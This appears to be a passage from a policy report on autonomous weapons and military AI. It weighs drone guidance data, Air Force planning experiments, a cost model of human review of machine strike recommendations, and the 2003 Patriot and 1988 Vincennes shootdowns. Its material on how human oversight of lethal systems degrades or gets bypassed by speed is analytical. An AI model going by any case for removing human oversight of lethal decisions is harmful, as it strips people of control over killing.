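This direction was already public in 2024, when Colonel Matt Strohmeyer told reporters that the Pentagon was moving from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions (The Washington Times, 2024). At the same event, Craig Martell, then the department's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Suitable software is also arriving. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes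 a product built from software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal without a prompt for each.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. An AI system that starts tasks under supervision falls between the two. Whether it is closer to supporting or controlling depends on the task and on whether the process stops if the human does nothing.

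### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the US Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a 30 November memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

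The command moves authority from the separate services, with their scattered drone programmes, to one four-star commander. Despite the command's name, its approved mission does not involve giving any particular decision to a machine. The memo tasks it with working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", more cheaply than the enemy can respond. The command is to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those the Army or Navy uses to buy equipment and develop its people.

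Who buys the drones could affect machine autonomy, because the buyer decides whether they can select targets, what they do when they lose contact, and how easily a brigade can change those settings.

### Down, up or out of the headquarters

Advocates of mission command and of mosaic warfare expect these systems to move authority to lower levels of command. A captain with a good shared map and a program that can find her a weapon has less need to ask headquarters. Delta supports this expectation to some extent. Software such as Maven could help too, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say its users can build their own displays and rearrange their workflows.

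The same map also lets a general see what the captain sees. Peter Singer described generals stepping into tactical decisions in *Tactical Generals* (2009), well before Maven. One four-star general proudly told Singer that he had spent two hours watching drone footage of a compound, ordered the strike himself and even chosen the size of the bomb. A general may have good reasons to step in, such as when the target is a head of state. But the captain then learns to wait for orders, and the general has less time for the rest of his command.

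A general cannot personally decide on 400 strikes a day, because at five minutes each the decisions would take more than 33 hours. Senior commanders who want to control a campaign of that size have to do it through rules that set which types of target come first, how certain an identification must be, and how much risk to civilians a lower commander may accept. Authority still moves up the chain of command, but senior commanders use it to set these rules instead of deciding on each strike.

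Somebody has to turn those rules into numbers, and doing so can move authority out of the headquarters altogether. Suppose a program scores each way of attacking the launcher by multiplying the target's value by the chance of success, then subtracting a penalty for each expected civilian casualty. The launcher is worth 10 points. Artillery has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, with 0.5 expected civilian casualties, while a drone has a 60 per cent chance, with 0.1 expected casualties.

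| Penalty per expected casualty | Artillery | Drone | Program recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 | Artillery |
| 5 points | 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | Neither over the other |
| 10 points | 8 − 5 = 3 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Drone |

The law does not specify such a penalty. If an engineer entered 1 as a placeholder and nobody changed it, the engineer has made a decision that belonged to the commander. She can still overrule the recommendation, but only if the screen shows that the drone was a close alternative and why it was not recommended. Real systems are more complicated, and some of their weights are learned in training rather than entered by a person, which makes the choice harder to find.

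Suppliers can also try to set limits openly. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) recounts that early in 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise not to use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets by themselves. The Pentagon refused, designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see the central issue as who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for such machines. In this case the government had other suppliers to choose from and could reject a condition it disliked.

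The military has less protection against choices that nobody states as conditions. Central Command could read Anthropic's terms and dispute them, but some of its staff apparently did not know that Maven would not warn them about an old file, so they had no reason to object. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend having the officers who use the software work alongside the engineers who write it, a practice from the XVIII Airborne Corps that would help. These officers can ask how the software handles a seven-year-old database entry and have the software changed before a war begins.

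## The argument that removing the human makes forces more effective

Armed forces pay for software such as Maven because they expect to fight better with it. Some advocates of autonomy go further and argue that a force becomes more effective when machines take over decisions altogether. The argument needs four premises:

1. For some decisions the human is the limiting factor, because people react slowly, lose track, make errors, or depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam.
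2. A machine makes those decisions at least as well under battle conditions.
3. Faster or more numerous decisions produce military results.
4. What the force loses along with the human is worth less than what it gains.

The argument can hold for one decision and fail for another, so each premise needs testing against particular decisions.

Taking people out of a decision also differs from taking them out of danger. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, people still operated the machines by remote control. Because remote control already kept infantry out of the attack, advocates of removing the human have to show what a force gains when nobody is steering or deciding either.

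### When the human is the limit

The best-documented case is flying a small attack drone. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show its camera feed and controls its angle, direction and power by hand. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a position it has already left.

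People in a headquarters are more likely to run out of attention. Officers in a US Air Force planning experiment had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the officers, unlike the best software, often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure.

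Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, where a pilot most needs control. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters about a strike from 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, and said there was "absolutely no way" to hit it without AI guidance.

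The weak point in that case is the radio link, though, and an army can replace it without removing the pilot. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and gives a jammer no signal to attack. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and can snag, so it will not suit every mission. But its spread shows that jamming alone is not enough to justify handing the decision to a machine.

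### Hit rates with AI guidance

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine use "terminal guidance", which takes over only for the last part of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target, places a cursor on it and locks on. Software then follows that part of the picture and steers the drone into the target, even if the radio link fails. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such module, Underdog, whose range grew from 400 to 2,000 metres after repeated updates.

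The pilot chooses the target but hands the steering to the machine, and can no longer call off the attack once the link is lost. High hit rates are therefore evidence that machines steer well, but almost no evidence of how well they choose targets.

The commonly quoted rates come from very different kinds of sources. CSIS interviewed soldiers and manufacturers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported an official's forecast in 2024. DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) compares developers' claims with the experience of a National Guard drone commander.

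| Source | Piloted by hand | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, interviews | 10–20% in general; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| The Christian Science Monitor, official's estimate and forecast | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% |
| DroneXL, sales pamphlet | No figure | Over 70% |
| Euromaidan Press, developers and a commander | About 80% for a skilled pilot with a good set-up | 80% claimed; the commander's own tests were inconclusive |

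None of these figures comes from a controlled trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. The published claims are also rarely clear about whether a rate of 75 per cent is a share of all drones launched or only of those that achieved a lock. The difference matters because if jamming or flat batteries brought down half the drones before the pilot could lock on, even perfect guidance would hit with only 50 per cent of those launched.

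CSIS reports that units need one or two AI-guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. Eight or nine attempts per hit implies a success rate of about 12 per cent, which is within the range CSIS gives for ordinary piloted missions, so its figures are at least consistent with one another.

The gain depends heavily on the operator's skill. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so the software raises a novice close to the level of an expert. The evidence is mixed for experts. Technicians in one of Ukraine's most advanced brigades told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. But the same brigade used a Bumblebee AI drone to hit a building after jammers had stopped two piloted drones. DW recounts reports that another AI drone, the German HX-2, often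 crashed soon after take-off in 2025 tests and had a low hit rate, which its maker, Helsing, disputes.

More recent accounts are more favourable. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes widespread use of terminal guidance on short-range drones from 2025 and on longer-range ones from 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, judged that Russian jamming had not kept pace with Ukraine's drones by mid-2026. Soldiers would be unlikely to adopt the software so widely if it did not help. In September 2026, however, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that AI could not fully replace the operator.

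### Machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force has tested a more ambitious transfer in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of a battle staff's work. The Air Force then compared the results with those of officers working without the tools.

The second experiment, in summer 2025, involved choosing a weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives the official results, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) adds a general's more cautious account. In the third experiment, in autumn 2025, the tools had to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan to protect a drifting warship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports those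 results for the Air Force. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes MASH, a larger experiment in May 2026 that linked three tools in sequence.

| Experiment | People without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, with accuracy "on par" |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |
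| MASH | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one captain's account |

The speed advantage is far too large for flaws in the experiments to explain, but the quality of the plans is harder to judge. Major General Robert Claude said after DASH-2 that not all of the software's plans would work and that its errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. This is compatible with accuracy "on par" with people, because people make bad plans too. But two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need about five hours to check the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem.

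The 97 per cent figure in DASH-3 compares the best of several tools with people in general, rather than with the best human team. Much of that result also depended on human preparation, because the company behind the tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the briefing so that its program could use it. Most of the officers were air specialists, but the problems involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had one hour, used unfamiliar substitutes for their classified systems, and were deliberately put under pressure.

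The simulation included weather only when staff added effects by hand, such as a closed airfield, so DASH-3 was a weak test for the kind of mistake that Claude described in the DASH-2 plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, acknowledged many of these limits and said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

### Air combat

AI has beaten people in simulated dogfights, where reaction time matters most. In the final of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program from the small American company Heron Systems beat the other teams' programs and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot all five times. The program received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors may not supply. It also took head-on gun shots that training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

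DARPA moved to real aircraft in 2023, when an AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Helsing's Centaur software fly a Gripen E fighter in trials of long-range combat, manoeuvring the aircraft and signalling to the pilot when to fire. These flights show that AI can handle a fighter aggressively and safely, but not how often it would beat human pilots in real aircraft or how it would fare against an enemy who jams, hides and fires back.

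### Heller's idealised human

A fair test of autonomous weapons also has to compare them with realistic humans. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics usually imagine a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He cites decades of psychological research showing that no such person exists, least of all in combat, because cognitive biases, fatigue and negative emotions distort soldiers' decisions. He concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than people do.

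DASH-3 supports his point about the baseline, because trained officers under pressure produced workable plans less than half the time. The USS *Vincennes* incident also supports it, because the crew overrode a correct identification. A critic who objects that a machine sometimes kills the wrong person has to ask how often people do so in the same conditions.

The rule also applies to Heller's comparison of today's soldiers with future machines, since the machines can be idealised too. Evidence that people are poor at identifying fighters doesn't establish that a particular program is better. That would require testing both on the same cases.

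### Unfamiliar terrain, decoys and shared errors

Battle conditions differ from test conditions, and trained software can perform badly when the difference is large. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. The model can assign the same confidence to wrong answers as to right ones, so the operator gets no warning. Engineers can retrain it only after they have noticed the problem and gathered new images. A person new to an area also makes mistakes, but may realise that the area is unfamiliar.

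The enemy will also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how eight US Marines tried to reach a robot that had been trained for days to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight because it had learned to recognise walking people, and the Marines did not look like them.

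CSIS reports that Ukrainian recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided that engineers keep updating it. The contest between deception and recognition therefore depends on which side adapts faster. The Institute for the Study of War noted in 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed human operators to modify or retrain their models for new environments.

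Drones in a fleet may also all make the same error, a risk that average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the brigade sends forty drones against launchers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a certain decoy for a launcher. If their errors are independent, about four drones are wasted and the attack still succeeds. If all forty run the same model and see the decoy from much the same angle, the chance that they all attack it is roughly 10 per cent. The expected loss is four drones in both cases, but a single decoy can defeat the whole attack only in the second. An enemy who discovers which decoy works can then make that failure almost certain by building more of them.

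As with Lavender, engineers can correct a shared error everywhere at once, but only after someone discovers it. That delay may be tolerable for a small drone attacking a trench, but a force that relies on one model for its whole air defence might be defeated before the error is fixed.

### When adding a person makes things worse

Most armies say they want people and machines to work together, on the assumption that each will catch the other's mistakes. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined how well people and AI perform together in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

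Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73 per cent and the combination 69. People who are worse than the AI at a task are probably also worse at judging when to overrule it. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

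Newer models have not removed the problem. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those without. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't use it, so most of its advantage disappeared when a doctor was in charge.

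This finding is the best experimental support for removing the human, and it is a reason not to add an officer to every process merely for reassurance. But its application to war is limited, because most of the experiments used stable tasks with known answers and no opponent. A human supervisor in war is supposed to help in rare cases that the software was not trained for, and an average over ordinary cases gives those little weight. An army also has to know that its machine decides better than the human before it can act on the finding, and it does not know this for most battlefield decisions.

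### From faster decisions to military results

A machine that decides faster than a human, and at least as well, makes a force more effective only if human decisions were slowing the force down. Producing courses of action, the task in DASH-3, is one of 13 steps that the Air Force counts in developing a plan. If all 13 took equally long, cutting the time for that step by 90 per cent would shorten the whole process by about 7 per cent. Tools for the other steps would save more time, until something that software cannot speed up, such as loading bombs, became the limit. In the air campaign against Iran, Maven could apparently process far more targets than the aircraft could strike.

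More hits do not translate directly into a stronger force either. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled combat with equations in which each side's losses depend on the number and lethality of its opponents. When every weapon can fire at any enemy, a force's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The U.S. Army War College notes that a force twice as large is therefore four times as powerful, whereas doubling each weapon's lethality only doubles the force's strength. Tripling a drone's hit rate from 25 to 75 per cent would be worth as much as having about 1.7 times as many drones (the square root of three). The model leaves out surprise, supply and morale, but it shows why an army might reasonably choose extra drones over more accurate ones.

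A hit also may not disable its target. Small Wars Journal's *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites data from Ukrainian special operators showing that it takes 10 to 15 FPV drones to stop one heavily protected armoured vehicle. In the paper's model, which uses estimated values, a cheap FPV drone disables such a vehicle 19 per cent of the time and an expensive loitering munition 47 per cent. On pessimistic assumptions, disabling 450 vehicles takes about 3,200 FPV drones, at €3.2 million, or 1,020 loitering munitions, at €35.8 million. The less accurate FPV drones cost about a tenth as much in total but require about three times as many flights, and therefore more skilled pilots and supplies, so accuracy matters most to a small force far from its depots.

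A force's choice of targets can matter more than its hit rate. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a RUSI study of Ukraine's long-range attacks, which found that only about one drone in ten gets through to well-defended sites. Ukrainian planners therefore look for undefended sites and for places with flammable or sensitive materials, where a few drones can start a chain of damage. In *Precise mass in action*, Plichta studied the campaign up to January 2025 and found that it did Russia severe harm even though air defences could shoot the drones down. Much of that result came from people identifying the targets whose loss would hurt Russia most.

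The attacks on Russian supply convoys since spring 2026 are the strongest evidence that machine guidance affects more than the single strike. Axe reports that AI-guided drones now operate up to about 150 miles behind the front, and thinks they may prove decisive. RSIS explains that moving depots further back may not help, since the drones can wait along lightly guarded stretches of road and attack convoys there. A pilot could hardly keep a radio link at such distances under jamming. The software therefore probably made attacks on this scale possible, but Russia was still fighting months after they began.

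An older case shows that more strikes don't necessarily bring a force closer to its strategic aims. Stanley McChrystal, who led American special operations forces in Iraq, wrote in *It Takes a Network* (2011) that his command went from 18 raids a month in August 2004 to 300 a month two years later. It did so mostly by sharing intelligence and letting junior people decide. Iraq was nevertheless far more violent in 2006 than in 2004. The raids may have prevented something worse, and violence fell sharply after 2007, but the United States also sent more troops that year and many Sunni tribes changed sides. The number of raids therefore doesn't show what effect they had. Counting strikes measures throughput, or how much work a force gets through, while effectiveness depends on whether that work advances the war's aims.

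CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that autonomous weapons bring only marginal advantages without a sound concept of how to use them.

### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain what a force might lose by removing the human. They divide a decision into four parts. *Data* is the information available, *prediction* fills in what the data does not directly show, *judgement* sets how much each possible outcome matters, and *action* carries out the choice. In their account, machine learning is a cheap way to make predictions.

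In the example of the brigade's launcher, the drone footage is data, and "90 per cent likely to be a launcher" is a prediction. Suppose the commander values destroying a launcher at 10 points and counts hitting a farmer's lorry as a loss of 40. If *p* is the probability that the object is a launcher, she should fire when 10*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, she fires. Now suppose that a ceasefire is about to begin, and killing a farmer could wreck it. She raises the loss to 190, which raises the threshold to 95 per cent, so she holds fire. Her judgement of the loss has changed the action, although the prediction is the same.

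Goldfarb and Lindsay then apply an idea from economics. When one good becomes cheaper, the goods used with it become more valuable, as cheap coffee raises the demand for milk. If prediction becomes easier, the brigade will have predictions about 400 objects instead of 40, and somebody has to decide how much each matters. Good data and human judgement therefore become more important, and the enemy has more reason to attack both.

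Their scheme also identifies where automation should work:

| | Judgement is clear in advance | Judgement is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automate | People and machines together |
| **Poor data** | Automation is premature | Leave it to people |

Steering a drone into a locked target belongs in the top left, because the data is a live picture and everyone agrees that getting closer to the target is better. Deciding whether a man in a village is a fighter usually belongs in the bottom right.

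### Whether language models weaken the claim

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, when the typical military AI classified images. A language model can read the commander's orders, infer that the ceasefire matters more than one launcher, and recommend waiting. The tools in DASH-3 received the "commander's intent" along with the missile data. Some judgement then looks like another kind of prediction, in which the model estimates what the commander would say if asked.

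For routine cases, this does weaken the claim. If the commander has made her priorities clear and the model applies them reliably, she adds little by repeating the reasoning 400 times. Machines could then meet most of the extra demand for judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected.

Prediction works less well when the commander has no settled judgement to predict. Before the ceasefire talks began, she may never have considered what a launcher was worth during them. A model will still produce an answer, but because she holds no view for it to estimate, that answer would be a new choice about the aims of the campaign, made by software that nobody authorised to set them. She could grant it that authority, but the case for doing so would have to be that its choices are better, and it is difficult to say by what standard.

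Evidence on how well models reproduce officers' judgement is limited. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed significantly over particular actions, and the models also differed from one another. Newer models may match experts more closely. The Air Force's measures leave the question open, because DASH-3 graded plans on whether they were viable and tactically valid, and a plan can be both without being worth carrying out. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as promising future experiments with ambiguous problems in which officers must weigh trade-offs and "there is no perfect answer". Those experiments would come much closer to testing judgement.

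Removing people may also make war easier to start, because a democracy's leaders face less restraint when they expect few of its own soldiers to die. Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, finds this one the most persuasive. He adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect, and remotely piloted drones already do. A government that counts only battlefield gains will miss this effect, though it comes more from fighting at a distance than from letting machines make decisions.

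### The brigade's decisions, sorted

Applied to the launcher near the village, the evidence gives different answers for different decisions:

| Decision | Does the argument hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the drone over the last kilometre | Holds | The link is likely to fail, software steers well, and the pilot has already chosen the target |
| Which weapons could do the job | Holds for listing options | Software is far faster and roughly as accurate, if somebody checks for subtle errors |
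| Where to look | Untested | A wrong guess may cost little, but no published trial compares machines with staff |
| What the object is | Fails for now | Trees, decoys and lorries are where recognition is weakest, and Maven's published scores were below those of analysts |
| Whether it is a lawful target | Untested | Nobody has published a comparison of software and military lawyers on the same cases |
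| Whether to fire | Fails | The commander has minutes, and the value of the launcher depends on aims that can change |
| When to stop | Fails if the link is lost | The weapon cannot learn that a school bus has stopped beside the launcher unless its own sensors recognise one |

Some of these answers could change quickly. A well-designed trial might show next year that software identifies launchers under trees better than analysts do. The answer on firing depends most on the situation, because it assumes the commander has time to think. If the launcher has already fired a missile at her headquarters, she may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot it down.

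## The trade-off between speed and human oversight

Suppose the launcher near the village has already fired, and the brigade's radar detects the missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 80 seconds. Whether a person can usefully review the decision to shoot it down depends on how much of that time the equipment needs, how many other missiles are coming, and how likely the reviewer is to notice a mistake.

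### Time budgets and reviewer load

The commander has only part of the 80 seconds to decide. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to track the missile steadily, the brigade has to destroy it at least six kilometres away, and an interceptor takes about seven seconds to fly that far. The missile crosses the six-kilometre line 60 seconds after detection, so the brigade must fire by the 53rd second. After the 10 seconds of tracking, she has 43 seconds to decide, or less if she wants time for a second shot.

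A missile five times as fast would cross the line after 12 seconds, but the radar and the interceptor together need 17, so the interception would come too late even if no human had to approve it. The commander would have to gain time beforehand, for example by placing a radar further forward. Detecting the slower missile at 48 kilometres instead of 24 would add 80 seconds.

A brigade can have too few reviewers even when there is enough time to review each threat individually. Suppose 20 threats appear within a minute and each takes 10 seconds to review. The reviews take 200 seconds in total, and one reviewer can do only 60 seconds of work in that minute, so the brigade needs at least four reviewers. Four are enough only if the threats arrive at a steady rate. If all 20 appear at once, four reviewers need 50 seconds, and the 43-second limit passes before they have finished the last four threats.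 A fifth reviewer would solve this, but the attacker can fire more missiles at once.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defence. A minimum time lets the operator intervene but does not give her the information to do it well. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack on an obviously wrong target, but it is too short to find out whether a vehicle under trees is a launcher.

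Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls the underlying problem "review latency". He argues that a machine has in practice acted without authority if it finishes an action before its supervisor can react. That is true only if the commander expected to be able to stop it. If she knowingly switched the system to automatic fire, she transferred the decision then. Oktenli proposes that machines pause before high-stakes actions and abort if no authorisation arrives. This default suits a loitering munition near a village, but in missile defence failing to fire can also kill people.

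### When a review is worth the delay

A simple model shows when a review pays. Its numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a machine recommends strikes, and each goes ahead unless a human reviewer rejects it. Let:

- *p* be the chance that a recommended strike is wrong
- *r* be the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong strike
- *f* be the chance that the reviewer rejects a correct strike
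- *q* be the chance that the delay loses a valid target
- *B* be the value of a correct strike
- *L* be the loss from a wrong strike

Without review, the average recommendation is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. With review, a correct strike succeeds only if the reviewer accepts it and the target is still there, which has a probability of (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*). A wrong strike goes ahead with a probability of 1 − *r*, assuming that delay alone never prevents one. The average recommendation is then worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)*B* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Subtracting one from the other shows that review pays when:

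*p·r·L* > (1 − *p*)·*B*·(*f* + *q* − *f·q*)

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is the value of the correct strikes that it loses.

Of 100 recommendations with *p* = 0.1, *f* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.1, 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. Review loses about 13 of the correct strikes through wrongful rejection or delay. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong recommendations prevents five wrong strikes, so review loses about 2.6 correct strikes for each wrong one prevented. If the reviewer catches only one in ten, review prevents a single wrong strike and still loses about 13 correct ones. The table shows how much greater the harm of a wrong strike must be than the benefit of a correct one for review to be worthwhile, with *p* and *f* unchanged.

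| Kind of review | *r* | *q* | Review pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.6*B* |
| Nominal, with the same delay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 13*B* |
| Hurried, with half the risk from delay | 0.1 | 0.05 | 8.8*B* |
| Careful, for a target that will stay put | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.1*B* |
| Careful, for a target that is often gone in time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5*B* |

Nominal review has most of the drawbacks of oversight but little of the benefit. In the extreme case, an officer approves everything, so *r* and *f* are both zero. She prevents no mistakes, but the delay still prevents nine of the 90 correct strikes. The hurried review in the table catches so few mistakes that it needs a much larger *L* to justify it than the careful review does.

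A more accurate machine also weakens the case for reviewing every recommendation. If only one in 100 is wrong, careful review is worthwhile only when *L* exceeds about 29*B*. The army might then send only the doubtful cases to human reviewers, if the machine can identify them.

The model puts dead civilians and destroyed launchers on one scale, although the law does not let a commander justify an unlawful strike by pointing to many useful ones. It treats errors as independent, but a reviewer who notices one timber lorry on the target list may lead engineers to correct the same mistake everywhere. It also assumes that delay never prevents a wrong strike, but a farmer's lorry, like a launcher, can drive away during the review. If one wrong target in ten leaves during a nominal review, the delay prevents as many wrong strikes as the reviewer does, and the threshold for nominal review falls from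 13*B* to about 7*B*.

No armed force appears to have published *r* for a targeting system in use. Without *r*, an army that requires human approval does not know whether the first or second row of the table applies to it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The case for speed is strongest in air defence. The American Patriot system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s describes it as one of the Pentagon's first systems with "lethal autonomy". Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 prepared for heavy missile attacks.

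The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage.

Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft. In March a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. SpaceNews reports that another battery locked on to an American F-16 two days later, and that a Patriot missile struck a US Navy jet the following week. The pilot of the Navy jet, which CNAS identifies as an F-18, also died. The software had classified one of the two downed aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

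Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a share of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The formula's *p* is this share of attacks that are wrong. The error rate per friendly sortie was far lower, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down about one in 20,000. But there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, and with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate produces enough false targets to make *p* high.

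Suppose, again for illustration, that a reviewer would have caught half of these mistakes and wrongly rejected one real missile in twenty. If losing an aircraft and letting a missile through were equally bad, review would have been worthwhile only if the delay let through fewer than about 6 per cent of the missiles. If letting a missile through were twice as bad, the limit would have fallen below 1 per cent. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so they had a serious reason to prefer automatic operation.

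However, the system was set up for an attack that never came. Nine missiles in 30 days would not have exhausted the operators' attention, even if each left them little time to respond. The Board concluded that the largely automatic protocol did not suit the conditions and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator oversight and control. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* agrees that operators are essential for preventing mistaken shootdowns but warns that the right balance between human and machine is hard to achieve.

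More oversight would not have been enough without better information. According to FlightGlobal, the battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for parts of its communications equipment to reach the Gulf. Its newly trained operators fired from 25 kilometres away in what US Central Command called "perceived self-defence". People were involved in the decision, but they had little information to check the software against. The wrong label presumably also made them think they had less time, because an anti-radiation missile would reach them sooner than a returning jet.

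Several of the remedies involved no delay. The Board wanted the military to repair the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier exercises, and to set up safe corridors for aircraft flying home. Both would reduce *p*. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the laboratory's team recommended effective operator control and asked how much expertise a Patriot crew needs, which bears on *r*.

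### The *Vincennes* and accurate data

In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread accurate sensor data and shot down an Iranian airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the ship's Aegis system could not identify types of aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the incident as a case of people overruling a correct identification by Aegis, but the crew had no such identification to overrule.

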